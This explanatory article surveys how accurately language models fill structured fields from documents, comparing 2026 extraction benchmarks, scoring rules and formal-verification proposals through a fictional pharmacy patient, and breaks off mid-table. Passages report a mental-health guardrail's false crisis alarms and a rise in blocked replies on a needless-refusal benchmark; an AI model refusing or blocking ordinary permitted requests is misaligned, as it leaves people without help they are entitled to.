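# How reliably language models extract structured facts from documents and web pages

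## What is structured extraction, and why would a verified system depend on it?

Structured extraction is the task of reading text written for people and entering its content into fixed fields that software can use. Examples include turning an insurance claim form into a database row or a hospital consultant's letter into an entry in a patient's file. Clerks and analysts used to do nearly all of this by hand, but companies increasingly give the work to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read and write. Other software then acts on the entries, often without anyone checking the original document.

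Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of 370 business documents, write the task as a function:

f: (document, schema) → (structured data, evidence)

The schema is the list of fields to fill. Each field has a name, a type (such as a number or a date) and a description in ordinary language of what belongs in it. One schema serves every document of a kind, so the same invoice schema has to work for invoices from every supplier. The structured data is a record, which is one filled-in copy of the schema. The evidence shows where the document supports each value, which is usually called grounding. In this benchmark, the evidence is a page and a box around the words. If the document gives no value for a field, the correct output is an explicit null, and any other output is an error.

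A document and a schema often allow more than one correct record, although writing extraction as a function assumes there is only one. For example, "date" on an invoice might mean the date of issue, delivery or payment. When several extraction systems disagreed about a value, Zhang and colleagues first asked whether more than one reading of the field was defensible. If so, they treated the schema as the problem and rewrote the field's description. Another benchmark, from Contextual AI and also called *ExtractBench* (2026), pairs each PDF and schema with a record that human annotators have validated. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), a tutorial, points out that a correctly formatted record may still be an incorrect extraction.

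### One letter, three kinds of output

Here is a constructed example, with a fictional patient. A hospital consultant writes to a pharmacy about Mrs Hale, aged 71. The letter asks for amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, and reports an eGFR of 52 (an estimate of how well her kidneys filter blood, on which the safe dose of many drugs depends). It does not mention allergies. A language model reads the letter with a four-field schema and, if it does the job properly, returns this record:

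```
drug:       amoxicillin
dose:       500 mg, three times a day
eGFR:       52
allergies:  null
```

The same letter could feed a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Mrs Hale, takes, amoxicillin). Triples are linked by shared names, so if the graph already holds (amoxicillin, belongs to, penicillins), a program can infer that Mrs Hale takes a penicillin, even though the letter doesn't state it. However, a record can hold null in its allergy field, whereas a graph would have no allergy triple for Mrs Hale whether the consultant wrote nothing about allergies or the model skipped a sentence.

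A state variable is a named quantity that describes the current situation and is updated from new text. After the letter arrives, `current_eGFR` holds 52. If a laboratory report next month gives 31, the variable changes to 31, and any rule that reads it may give a different result. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes this kind of system for clinical guidelines. A language model turns a patient's notes into values for the conditions in the guideline, and a program that contains no language model uses those values to follow the guideline's decision graph. If a condition needs a calculation, the model copies out only the raw evidence and the program does the arithmetic. The same values always lead along the same path, which makes a decision easy to inspect, but the program doesn't correct a value that was already wrong when it received it.

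### Guaranteed-safe AI

Another advantage of fixed rules is that people can prove things about them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes basing the safety of powerful AI systems on such proofs. They object that testers can miss things, and note that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts.

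The *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. It is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set because the designers may not know which distribution is correct.

The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. For a pharmacy, the number might be the probability that no patient receives a drug they are allergic to.

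The *verifier* is the procedure that computes or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

The specification takes the world model as one of its two arguments, so the guarantee is always relative to that model, even when the verifier proves that the probability of failure is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to infer from data and observations.

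Extracted facts come in at this point. The formal definition separates states of the world (S) from observations (O). Mrs Hale's allergy, if she has one, belongs to S, while her record belongs to O, and the policy chooses using only past observations and actions. Designers can write into the world model that the allergy field is sometimes wrong, or they can treat the field as if it were the allergy, in which case the proof starts from a false fact whenever the field is wrong. It is disputed whether the more careful modelling leaves a guarantee worth having. One of the paper's sketches, a medical diagnosis agent, parses diagnostic notes, but the world model listed for it covers the human body and environmental factors, with no mention of how reliable the notes are.

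The proposal has public funding through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme's toolkit would no longer aim narrowly at controlling physical systems, and would extend to software, hardware and "more informal knowledge". The current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), goes further, listing health-record integration and the construction of scientific knowledge bases among the possible applications. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the work of proving. The programme aims to build a database in which every stored theorem is true, given the proof checker and its axioms. A statement such as "Mrs Hale has no allergies" is not a theorem, so it would have to be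 entered as an assumption.

### Small systems that already work this way

*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to decide whether an AI agent's proposed action is allowed, given a reviewed policy, the history so far and a "trusted state". *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a logic solver to check whether the conclusion of a radiology report follows from its findings. That check takes the findings as given, so a report could pass with findings that no radiologist would see in the image.

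A guardrail for mental-health chatbots shows the division of labour in more detail. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) report that two trainee clinical psychologists settled the rules, such as when a reply must include a crisis line. A solver proved seven theorems about the rules, and a separate run covered all 393,216 valid combinations of the sixteen facts that the rules use. A language model extracts fifteen of those facts from the conversation, and an exact text search supplies the last. Identical facts yield identical decisions, but Lyu and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the rule evaluation. On the one check that they could score against the clinicians' labels, the guardrail's rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the same language model judging the conversation directly. This result doesn't contradict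 the theorems, which don't cover the accuracy of the sixteen facts.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that translates ordinary language into logic and then checks the logic against a customer's rules. Its documentation advises customers who get an unexpected result to check the translation first, because the mathematical step is correct in most cases. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measurement. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of leaving the last step to symbolic rules instead of the model. For clinical-trial eligibility, a decision that combines only three extracted facts, this raised the score by 19.9 percentage points to 74.5%. The remaining errors cannot come from faulty logic, so they must come from the extracted facts or from rules that do not quite fit the cases.

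### What a proof about the allergy field covers

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers have proved that their software never releases a drug that the patient's allergy field rules out. Write A(r) for the set of drugs that the allergy field of record r rules out, including every member of any class it names. The theorem is then, for every drug d and every record r:

release(d, r) ⇒ d ∉ A(r)

Now write A* for the drugs to which Mrs Hale is in fact allergic. What she needs is a different statement:

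release(d, r) ⇒ d ∉ A*

The second follows from the first if A* ⊆ A(r), meaning the field includes everything she is really allergic to. Nothing in the software's code can establish that. The condition allows extra entries, which may delay a prescription, but not missing ones, which may be fatal.

Suppose further that Mrs Hale once had a severe reaction to penicillin, and that the consultant did not know. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.

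| Entry in the allergy field | Does it match the letter? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| null, which the software reads as an empty list | yes | releases amoxicillin |
| null, which the software reads as "unknown" | yes | holds the drug and asks a person |
| "none" | no | releases amoxicillin |
| "sulfonamides" (the wrong drug class) | no | releases amoxicillin, and would hold a sulfonamide that she could safely take |

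The theorem is true in every row, but in three of them the pharmacy gives the patient a dangerous drug despite a valid proof that it has released nothing on her list.

The entry "none" is probably the worst of these. The model hallucinated it where the letter has no information about allergies, yet it looks as if somebody asked and the patient has none. Ammann's programme plans run-time checks that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and flag anomalies, but they are unlikely to flag "none", since it is correct for most patients. The entry can also stay in the file for years before anyone prescribes a penicillin. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which a failure starts at one stage, such as observation or memory, and becomes visible at another.

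When the extractor returns null, the outcome depends on a design decision that the theorem does not cover. Many programs treat a missing list as an empty one, which would turn a faithful extraction into a harmful release. The engineers could extend the specification so that null blocks release. Lyu and colleagues do something similar in their guardrail, where any fact that the extractor cannot determine takes its more cautious value. When they tried a revised specification on 500 health prompts from a benchmark of needless refusals, the share of replies that the guardrail blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The changed rules account for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded extraction prompt accounts for the rest. They trace the effect to the cautious default combined with 56 prompts on which the extractor's answers fell outside the schema. The clinicians saw the increase and kept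 the default, although Lyu and colleagues have no evidence either way on whether it catches a crisis that other policies would miss. A pharmacy that held every prescription with a null allergy field would face the same tradeoff, and if most letters omit allergies, its staff would soon look for ways to bypass the software.

### Matching the document and being true

Whether an extracted value matches the document, which is fidelity to the source, is a separate question from whether the document is true. If the consultant typed an eGFR of 52 when the laboratory had reported 25, a model that enters 52 has extracted the value correctly, but the pharmacy has a false kidney value. If the model invents "penicillin" for the allergy field, the extraction is wrong even if the patient happens to be allergic to penicillin. A correctly extracted value can also be out of date. An eGFR of 52 may have been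 right on the day of the test but badly out of date by the time the pharmacist reads it.

Extraction benchmarks measure fidelity, because their reference answers come from the documents. For the long lists in their collection, Zhang and colleagues even choose the values first and generate the document from them, so whether the document is true never comes up. This is a sensible way to test extraction, but a score of 99% would measure only how often the pharmacy's record agrees with the letter, which could itself be wrong about Mrs Hale.

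Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, build this distinction into a formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message. They separate accepted domain knowledge from knowledge that the system derives from its sources, which may be wrong, incomplete, stale or inconsistent. A body of knowledge may support a claim, its negation, both or neither, so failing to support a claim is different from supporting its negation. The letter supports neither the presence nor the absence of a penicillin allergy, so extracting "none" instead of null would add a denial that the letter doesn't contain.

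They also define when a guard, the check that lets an action through, is sound. Given a set of possible worlds, a sound guard accepts an observation only if every world that matches it passes the checks. The letter matches a world in which Mrs Hale tolerates penicillin and another in which it could kill her. A sound guard therefore cannot release amoxicillin based on the letter alone, however accurate the extraction. It needs another observation that distinguishes the two worlds, such as her family doctor's record or her own answer when the pharmacist asks.

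## How are extraction errors defined and counted?

Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers classify and count errors differently. Most errors fall into five classes: output with an invalid structure, omissions, hallucinated values, wrong values, and correct values attached to the wrong record.

An output has invalid structure if software cannot read it or if it breaks the schema. Most systems return records as JSON, a text format with named and nested fields, in which one stray comma can make a whole record unreadable. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scores every value in such a record as zero. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) substitutes an empty table, so the failure counts as a set of omissions. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), a study of heart-scan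 reports, counts badly formatted outputs separately and removes them before scoring values.

For readable output, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, who built Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, distinguish three states of a field. It can be present (it holds a value), null (it is explicitly empty) or MISSING (the output doesn't contain the field at all). Comparing the output with the source then gives most of the remaining classes:

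| | Output has a value | Output has null | Field is MISSING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source gives a value | correct, or a wrong value | omission | omission |
| Source gives no value | hallucinated value | correct | depends on the scoring rules |

Distinguishing null from MISSING helps developers of the software that receives the output. A null for blood pressure amounts to a claim that the letter doesn't mention it. If the field is absent, the model may have reached its output limit, and the software can retry the extraction. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) counts both as a missing value, but penalizes an absent field twice because its name is missing too.

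Correct values attached to the wrong record should be counted as a separate class of error, because every value is still present in the output. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues gave models 48 short records and the rules for arranging them, and asked only for the same data as nested JSON. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Most of its misplaced records fell outside the required structure, where a schema check can often catch them. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model of similar size, instead put records under the wrong heading of a correct structure, which a schema check accepts. In 98.6% of the misplacements that the researchers could trace, the whole record had moved, so nothing inside it would look odd. Two larger models placed over 99% of the values correctly on the same task. A similar error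 can arise before the language model reads anything. *ParseBench-2* (2026) describes table-reading software that mistakes the boundaries between rows and swaps two values.

### Scoring one record

Suppose the consultant sends a longer letter about Mrs Hale, who now takes two drugs. The schema has 20 fields, and the letter gives values for 12 of them. This constructed output contains every kind of error except invalid structure:

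| Fields | Letter | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| name, age, hospital, consultant, date | five values | the same five values | 5 correct |
| first drug, second drug | amoxicillin, ramipril | amoxicillin, ramipril | 2 correct |
| first dose, second dose | 500 mg, 5 mg | 5 mg, 500 mg | 2 misplaced |
| eGFR | 52 | 25 | 1 wrong value |
| blood pressure, pulse | 138/82, 76 | null, null | 2 omissions |
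| allergies | no value | "none" | 1 hallucinated value |
| weight, height and five others | no value | null | 7 correct nulls |

Write C for the correct values (7), P for the values that the model entered (11) and G for the values that the letter gives (12). *Precision* is the share of entered values that are correct, *recall* is the share of the letter's values that the model got right, and *F1* is their harmonic mean:

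precision = C / P  recall = C / G  F1 = 2C / (P + G)

Singh and colleagues mainly measure value accuracy, the share of fields in the reference answers that the output matches exactly. They also report path recall, the share of those fields that appear in the output at all, and the share of perfect records, in which everything matches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues add value preservation, which gives credit for a value wherever it appears in the output.

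| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Path recall | 20/20 | 100% |
| Value preservation (nulls excluded) | 9/12 | 75% |
| Value accuracy (correct nulls included) | 14/20 | 70% |
| Precision | 7/11 | 64% |
| F1 | 14/23 | 61% |
| Recall | 7/12 | 58% |
| Perfect records | 0/1 | 0% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise several of these numbers for a record that lists Mrs Hale's ramipril dose at about fifty times the usual maximum.

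Papers differ even in how they define precision and recall. The formulas above count a wrong value against both. *Agents-K1* (2026) counts it against precision only, so recall becomes 7/9, or 78%. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* (Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues, 2026) counts it against recall only, so precision becomes 7/8, or 88%. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a "factual rate", the share of entered values for which the reference has a value, even a different one. Mrs Hale's record scores 10/11, or 91%, on this measure, although three of those ten values are wrong. The paper also reports a separate score for whether the values agree, without which the factual rate means little.

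These measures also do not establish which kind of error is worse. The study of heart-scan reports treats an invented measurement as worse than a missed one, but when Tenckhoff and colleagues compared prompts, they deducted two points for a missing value and one for a deviating value or an extra field. Neither rule suits every field in a pharmacy's schema, because omissions are more dangerous in the allergy field, while an invented kidney value could lead to a harmful dose.

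### Choosing the denominator

Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read 20 research papers and fill in 38 attributes, such as manufacturer and battery type, for each sensor used. Two experts did the same by hand and found 36 sensors. For each sensor, the researchers counted the hallucinated values, meaning those GPT-4o entered when the paper gave none, and divided by 38. The median was 2.63%, or one hallucinated value per sensor, and the mean was 3.54%.

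A model can only hallucinate a value where the source leaves a blank, though. Dividing hallucinated values by blanks instead of by all fields gives a rate at least as high, because blanks cannot outnumber fields. The papers supplied only 289 of the 1,368 possible values (36 sensors times 38 attributes), which leaves about 30 blanks per sensor. One hallucinated value is therefore about 3.3% of a sensor's blanks, and the mean rate rises to roughly 4.5%. The difference is modest here because most attributes were blank. If a source filled 34 of the 38 fields, one hallucinated value would still be 2.63% of the fields but 25% of the blanks.

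The researchers mention the alternative but say they kept 38 so that they could compare sensors with different numbers of blanks. That is reasonable for that purpose, but a pharmacist who wants to know how often the model invents an allergy status when a letter mentions none needs the rate per blank.

Seven of the 36 sensors have no hallucination rate because GPT-4o never found them and so couldn't invent attributes for them. The study's other scores also call for caution. Precision equals accuracy for every sensor, and recall is 100% for every sensor that GPT-4o found. The stated definitions would rarely produce this pattern, but it would appear if the researchers had counted each attribute correctly left blank as a true positive and each error as a false positive. For four sensors in one paper, the reported accuracy of 97% corresponds to one error in 38 attributes, but the hallucination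 rate of 10.53% corresponds to four.

If reviewers check only the values that a model extracted, the denominator doesn't include the ones it missed. The clinicians who validated *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, recorded 231 omissions. The scoring counts these as errors and includes them in the denominator, but it excludes items that can't be judged right or wrong from the source text.

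Shares of errors can also mislead, because one type's share can rise while its count falls. On one dataset in *ArticleMiner* (2026), omissions made up 75.5% of the 2,697 errors from ordinary prompting with examples and 92.1% of the new system's 1,721 errors. These shares correspond to a drop in omissions from about 2,036 to 1,585.

### When an entry counts as correct

Exact matching is easy to run and repeatable, but it rejects many answers that a person would accept. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, a model loses the point for writing "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", or for leaving the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number. It also loses the point for changing a target age of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which is a real error.

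Their softer measure gives partial credit for shared words by applying the F1 formula to words instead of fields. The wrong age range scores 57% because "to" and "35" match. "United States" scores zero against a reference of "American", even though both mean the same nationality. Word overlap therefore can't reliably separate harmless rewording from factual errors.

Studies also differ in how closely a number must match. Lu and colleagues accept a difference of up to 2%, so an eGFR of 53 would be accepted when the correct value is 52, whereas the heart-scan study counts close values as errors. Ferguson and colleagues let the schema set a rule for each field, such as an exact match for an identifier and a small tolerance for a sum of money. This seems the most sensible approach, since no single rule suits both a policy number and a company's name. The size of the scored item varies too. *Evaluating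 Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* treats each row of a student's transcript as one item, so one wrong grade makes the whole row wrong.

Scoring a list also requires deciding which extracted item to compare with which reference item. Singh and colleagues match items by position. If a model listed ramipril 5 mg first and amoxicillin 500 mg second, and the reference had them in the opposite order, both names and both doses would count as wrong, although the lists are medically the same. They defend this method for sequences such as speakers' turns in a meeting, but acknowledge that it over-penalises lists in which order doesn't matter.

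Lu and colleagues instead compute the similarity between every extracted record and every reference record from a paper. They match the most similar pair first and continue with the remaining records until either set runs out. They set no minimum similarity, so a wholly invented record can be paired with a real one that the model missed. Their scoring then counts a set of wrong values instead of a hallucinated record and an omission.

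Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to do the pairing and to judge whether free text means the same thing. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each answer, and anything at or above 0.7 passes. Two of the six models it graded were newer Gemini models, so the judge may share their blind spots. A model judge can recognise "ABC Corp" as "ABC Corporation", but it may detect some kinds of error much better than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that, on clinical notes, model judges are good at spotting incorrect additions but poor at spotting omissions. One common rule for finding omissions flagged 98.7% of clean notes, so a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. *Agents-K1* uses a model to count the missed items in its recall formula. If that model overlooks omissions, the reported recall will be too high.

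### Averaging over fields, records and documents

Accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by field or by record. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (2025), by Goh and Mueller, gives the example of two records with three fields each and one error in total. Field accuracy is 5/6, but only 1/2 of the records are perfect. Both work for Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting errors in data and model output. On their test of finding personal information in text, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right and 46% of records perfect. Independent errors at that rate across 56 fields would leave only about 30% of records perfect, so the errors probably cluster in difficult documents.

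Averaging by document can hide errors that are concentrated in one document. GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 88% in the sensor study is an average over 17 papers. Six of the seven sensors that GPT-4o missed came from one paper, which counts as only one of the 17. Averaging the published accuracies over all 36 sensors gives 76%, and averaging over the 29 sensors that GPT-4o found gives 95%.

Pooling all fields has the opposite weakness, because one large schema can dominate the result. In Contextual AI's benchmark, financial filings supplied 84% of the field evaluations, and no model produced a valid record for any filing. The pass rate was 4.6% overall, 28.0% without the filings, and 72.9% among valid outputs. Ferguson and colleagues warn that valid outputs tend to come from easier documents, so the 72.9% figure doesn't predict how models would do on the filings if someone fixed the formatting.

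### Errors in the reference answers

All these scores depend on the reference answers being right. After people and a language model had checked their text set, Singh and colleagues drew five random samples of 100 records from it and estimated that about 3% of the answers were still wrong. They corrected the errors they found, but any errors outside the samples remain. Contextual AI used three annotators and reviewed their work, but didn't report how often two of them agreed.

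Goh and Mueller go further, writing that every public benchmark they examined was full of erroneous and inconsistent reference answers. In a collection of financial texts, for instance, annotators marked an item in one passage but omitted its equivalent in another. The claim needs independent confirmation because their article gives examples instead of an error rate for each benchmark, and they found the errors with their own company's product. They repeat the claim in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which introduces corrected versions of two public datasets.

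The effect on a measured score is easy to bound. Write e for the model's true error rate, r for the error rate of the reference answers, and d for the rate at which the two disagree, which is what a benchmark measures. Wherever the model is wrong, either it disagrees with the reference or the reference is wrong too, so e can be at most d + r. Similar reasoning gives the lower limit:

|d − r| ≤ e ≤ d + r

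If r, the share of reference answers that are wrong, is 3% and a model's measured error is also 3%, its true error could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. It would be 0% if the model disagreed only with the mistaken reference answers, and 6% if it repeated all of the annotators' mistakes and made as many of its own. The benchmark also couldn't establish that a model with a measured error of 3% is better than one with 4%. At a measured error of 17%, close to the best result on Singh and colleagues' text set, the true rate would be between 14% and 20%, so mistaken reference answers can't explain most of the measured error, although strict matching may explain some of it.

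Researchers can correct reference answers by rechecking the records where the model and the annotators disagree, but the result is biased if they recheck only those. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), which covers sorting arguments into types, rechecked 46 such disagreements and found that many of the supposed errors were the annotators' own. Correcting for this would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The study calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the records where the model and the annotators agreed, and some of those shared answers may be wrong. In Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' study, experts changed a few reference answers after seeing GPT-4o's output, and GPT-4o's values for those items no longer counted as hallucinations. It would be fairer to also recheck a random sample of the agreements, ideally with reviewers who can't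 see the model's answer.

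## How accurate are current models on documents?

On a short, cleanly printed form, the best language models copy about 98% of the values correctly. On documents of more than 50 pages, models that must return the whole record in a single answer often leave out most of it. The length of the required output explains much of this difference, and strict scoring explains some of the rest.

Most of the evidence comes from five benchmarks published in 2026. Models scored highest on *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), which uses one-page US government forms, and lowest on Ferguson and colleagues' small set of PDFs, which includes company filings.

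| Benchmark | Material | Systems | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzelay and colleagues | 1,777 one-page forms | 20 | 98.0% of fields exactly right |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | 995 synthetic emails | 23 | F1 of 96%, with partial credit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 370 business documents of up to 192 pages | 14 | F1 of 95.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 page images turned into text, 115 meeting transcripts | 21 | 83.0%, 67.2% and 23.7% of values exactly right |
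| Ferguson and colleagues | 35 PDFs of up to 218 pages | 6 | 6.9% of fields passed |

### Short forms and emails

To build their benchmark, Barzelay and colleagues at IBM used software to fill every box of a blank form with a unique placeholder such as TXT_042. A language model read the form and wrote a schema around the placeholders, which software then replaced with realistic names, dates and amounts. The researchers therefore knew every value without anyone having to read the form, but the reference answers could still put a value in the wrong field, for example if the language model had swapped the city and the state. After automatic checks, an audit by a second model and a human review of the 428 documents that model flagged, the researchers estimate that about 98.5% of the reference answers are right.

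Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields exactly right when it read the forms as images. If 1.5% of the reference answers are wrong, its true error rate could be between 0.5% and 3.5%. Barzelay and colleagues audited a sample of its errors and attributed 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of the measured 2% error rate to wrong reference answers, so a true rate near 1.4% seems most likely.

Even at this accuracy, only 82.8% of the records were perfect, although the median form has 11 fields. At the same error rate, if errors were independent, about 13% of records with 100 fields would be perfect, and almost none with 369 fields would be.

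These forms are also easier than most paperwork. Software filled them in with typed text, and the researchers removed all checkboxes. Every scored field has a value, so the benchmark barely tests whether a model returns nothing for a blank field.

Accuracy depends on the software that prepares a document for the model. GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received a form as plain text, and 95.8% when extra spaces kept the columns roughly in position. In plain text, a number that stood under a column heading just comes next in the line, so the model has to infer which heading it belongs to. GPT-4o scored 94.8% from the image alone and 96.9% from the image and spaced text together.

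Small models can fail by returning a copy of the schema's structure instead of the values. A version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 93.3% on forms with flat schemas but 26.8% on those with fields inside other fields, where most of its failures were of this kind. Training specifically for extraction can largely fix such problems. One 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.7% to 90.8% after such training.

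Tenckhoff and colleagues tested extraction from short emails, such as sick-leave requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o wrote the emails from records with about five to ten fields, and people checked the emails. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, tied for the best extraction score, an F1 of 0.96, but each got only about 52% of the emails entirely right. GPT-4o made at least one error in 473 of the 995 emails, and in 96.4% of those it entered a wrong value. Missing values were much rarer.

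The F1 score overstates accuracy because it gives partial credit for similar wording and some credit for correct field names. The 52% probably understates it, because the schema for IT support requests includes a "detailed description" of the problem, and a model that paraphrases the employee's complaint gets no credit for the whole record.

### What the 83% on text means

Free-text fields cause the same trouble in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. Each of its 5,000 text records contains Wikipedia passages, a question whose answer usually requires combining two of them, and a schema for the answer. The best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 82.5%, although 99.9% of its output fitted the schema.

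One example from Singh and colleagues asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. The record has six values, which are two names, two nationalities, a yes or no, and a free-text explanation labeled "reasoning". Only exact matches count, so a model that got the other five values right but worded a correct explanation differently would score 83%. The top score on the benchmark also happens to be 83%, but this does not show that the best models misread one fact in six.

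The set-up also limited some models' performance. Singh and colleagues turned off reasoning, where a model works through a problem before answering, wherever the provider allowed it, and ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. They argue that extraction mostly involves finding and copying what is already in the text. This argument is reasonable for invoices but weaker for questions that require linking two passages.

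The researchers conclude that a model's size doesn't predict its accuracy, citing the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which scored 79.8% against GPT-5's 79.5%. A gap of 0.3 points is too small to support that conclusion when about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. The eight best models are within 2.1 points of each other. One of them, Interfaze-Beta, comes from the researchers' own company.

### Page images and meeting transcripts

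Singh and colleagues also gave the models text for their other two sets. Text-recognition software had already converted the page images, and the meetings came with accurate transcripts, so the results exclude most errors in reading images or transcribing speech. The researchers expect lower scores on meetings if speech-recognition software has to produce the transcript.

On the page images, Gemma 4 31B led with 67.2%, nearly ten points ahead of GLM-4.7. The researchers write that fitting the schema is not the bottleneck here, but their own numbers suggest otherwise for several models. Since invalid output scores zero, dividing the score by the share of valid outputs gives the approximate accuracy of the valid ones:

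| Model | Valid output | Values right, all output | Values right, valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 54.6% | 59.3% |

Gemma's lead over GLM-4.7 comes entirely from producing more usable records. The last column may make models that failed on the hardest pages look better than they are, but invalid output clearly lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by many points. Some of these failures probably come from the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word, and an answer cut off in the middle of a table can't be read as JSON.

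On the meeting transcripts, the main problem is wrong values. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 23.7%, and even among its valid outputs only about 28% of the values matched. When the provider enforced the schema, the share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but the accuracy of those outputs hardly changed. No model got more than 0.9% of the records entirely right.

Strict matching partly explains the low score. The word-overlap score for the same Gemini output was 46.4%, about twice the exact score, so many answers shared wording with the reference without matching it. People in meetings also revise figures and discuss decisions without stating them directly, so there is often no exact phrase to copy. Models seem to be much worse at extracting facts from meetings than from forms, but the 23.7% exact score is a poor measure of how well they understand a meeting.

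### Wide schemas

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDFs, using five schemas. The widest schema has 369 fields and covers the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. The six models produced no valid record in 42 attempts across seven of these filings.

In 20 of these 42 failures, the model left a stray comma before a closing bracket, and in 19 it returned nothing readable. A short repair program could delete the commas, but the scoring gave those 20 outputs zero regardless of how many of their values were correct.

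The filings supply most of the scored fields, so a model that answered every field in the other four sets correctly would get an overall pass rate of only 16.3%. The actual pass rate was 4.6% overall and 72.9% among valid outputs.

Results on the other sets suggest that reading a long document is easier than writing a long record. The loan contracts averaged 137 pages, but their schema has only 13 fields, and the OpenAI and Google models had pass rates of 81% to 87%. Anthropic's two models scored zero because the company's interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. Excluding those zeros, the average is 84.4% instead of the reported 56.3%.

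Research papers were much shorter, at 42 pages on average, and their schema has only 16 fields. However, one field is the reference list, which can hold more than a hundred entries, and a correct record takes about 25,000 tokens. The pass rate was 20.8%. Three-page sports results had an even lower pass rate, 12.5%, although 90% of the output was valid. This is partly because of the scoring, since a few structural errors in a nested list of athletes can fail the whole list even if most of the values are right.

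Ferguson and colleagues name schema breadth as the main predictor of failure in one passage and output length in another. Their five schemas are too few to separate the two effects. Research papers and filings require about the same amount of output, but 39% of the records for papers were valid and none of those for filings were, so breadth probably adds some difficulty beyond that of output length.

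By July, results on large schemas had improved. Zhang and colleagues' test included 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, among them tax returns with up to 1,368. Codex, an OpenAI program in which a model can write and run code, completed all 35 using GPT-5.5 and scored 90.3%. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model that gave each record in a single answer, also completed them all and scored 87.8%. These results disprove any general claim that language models cannot fill a schema of several hundred fields. However, the tax returns are easier than the company filings in one respect, because many of their fields are blank and a correct null earns credit. The company filings held about 317 single values each, as well as lists.

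Among other systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35 documents, and Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex, scored 10.9% with the model Opus 4.8.

### Long documents and missing rows

Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, the extraction software that took first place. They ran LlamaExtract at its most expensive tier but ran Codex, which came second overall with 93.6%, at a low reasoning setting. The two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that LlamaExtract is better. The dataset and scoring code are public, so competitors can check the ranking.

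The scores fall very differently as documents get longer:

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
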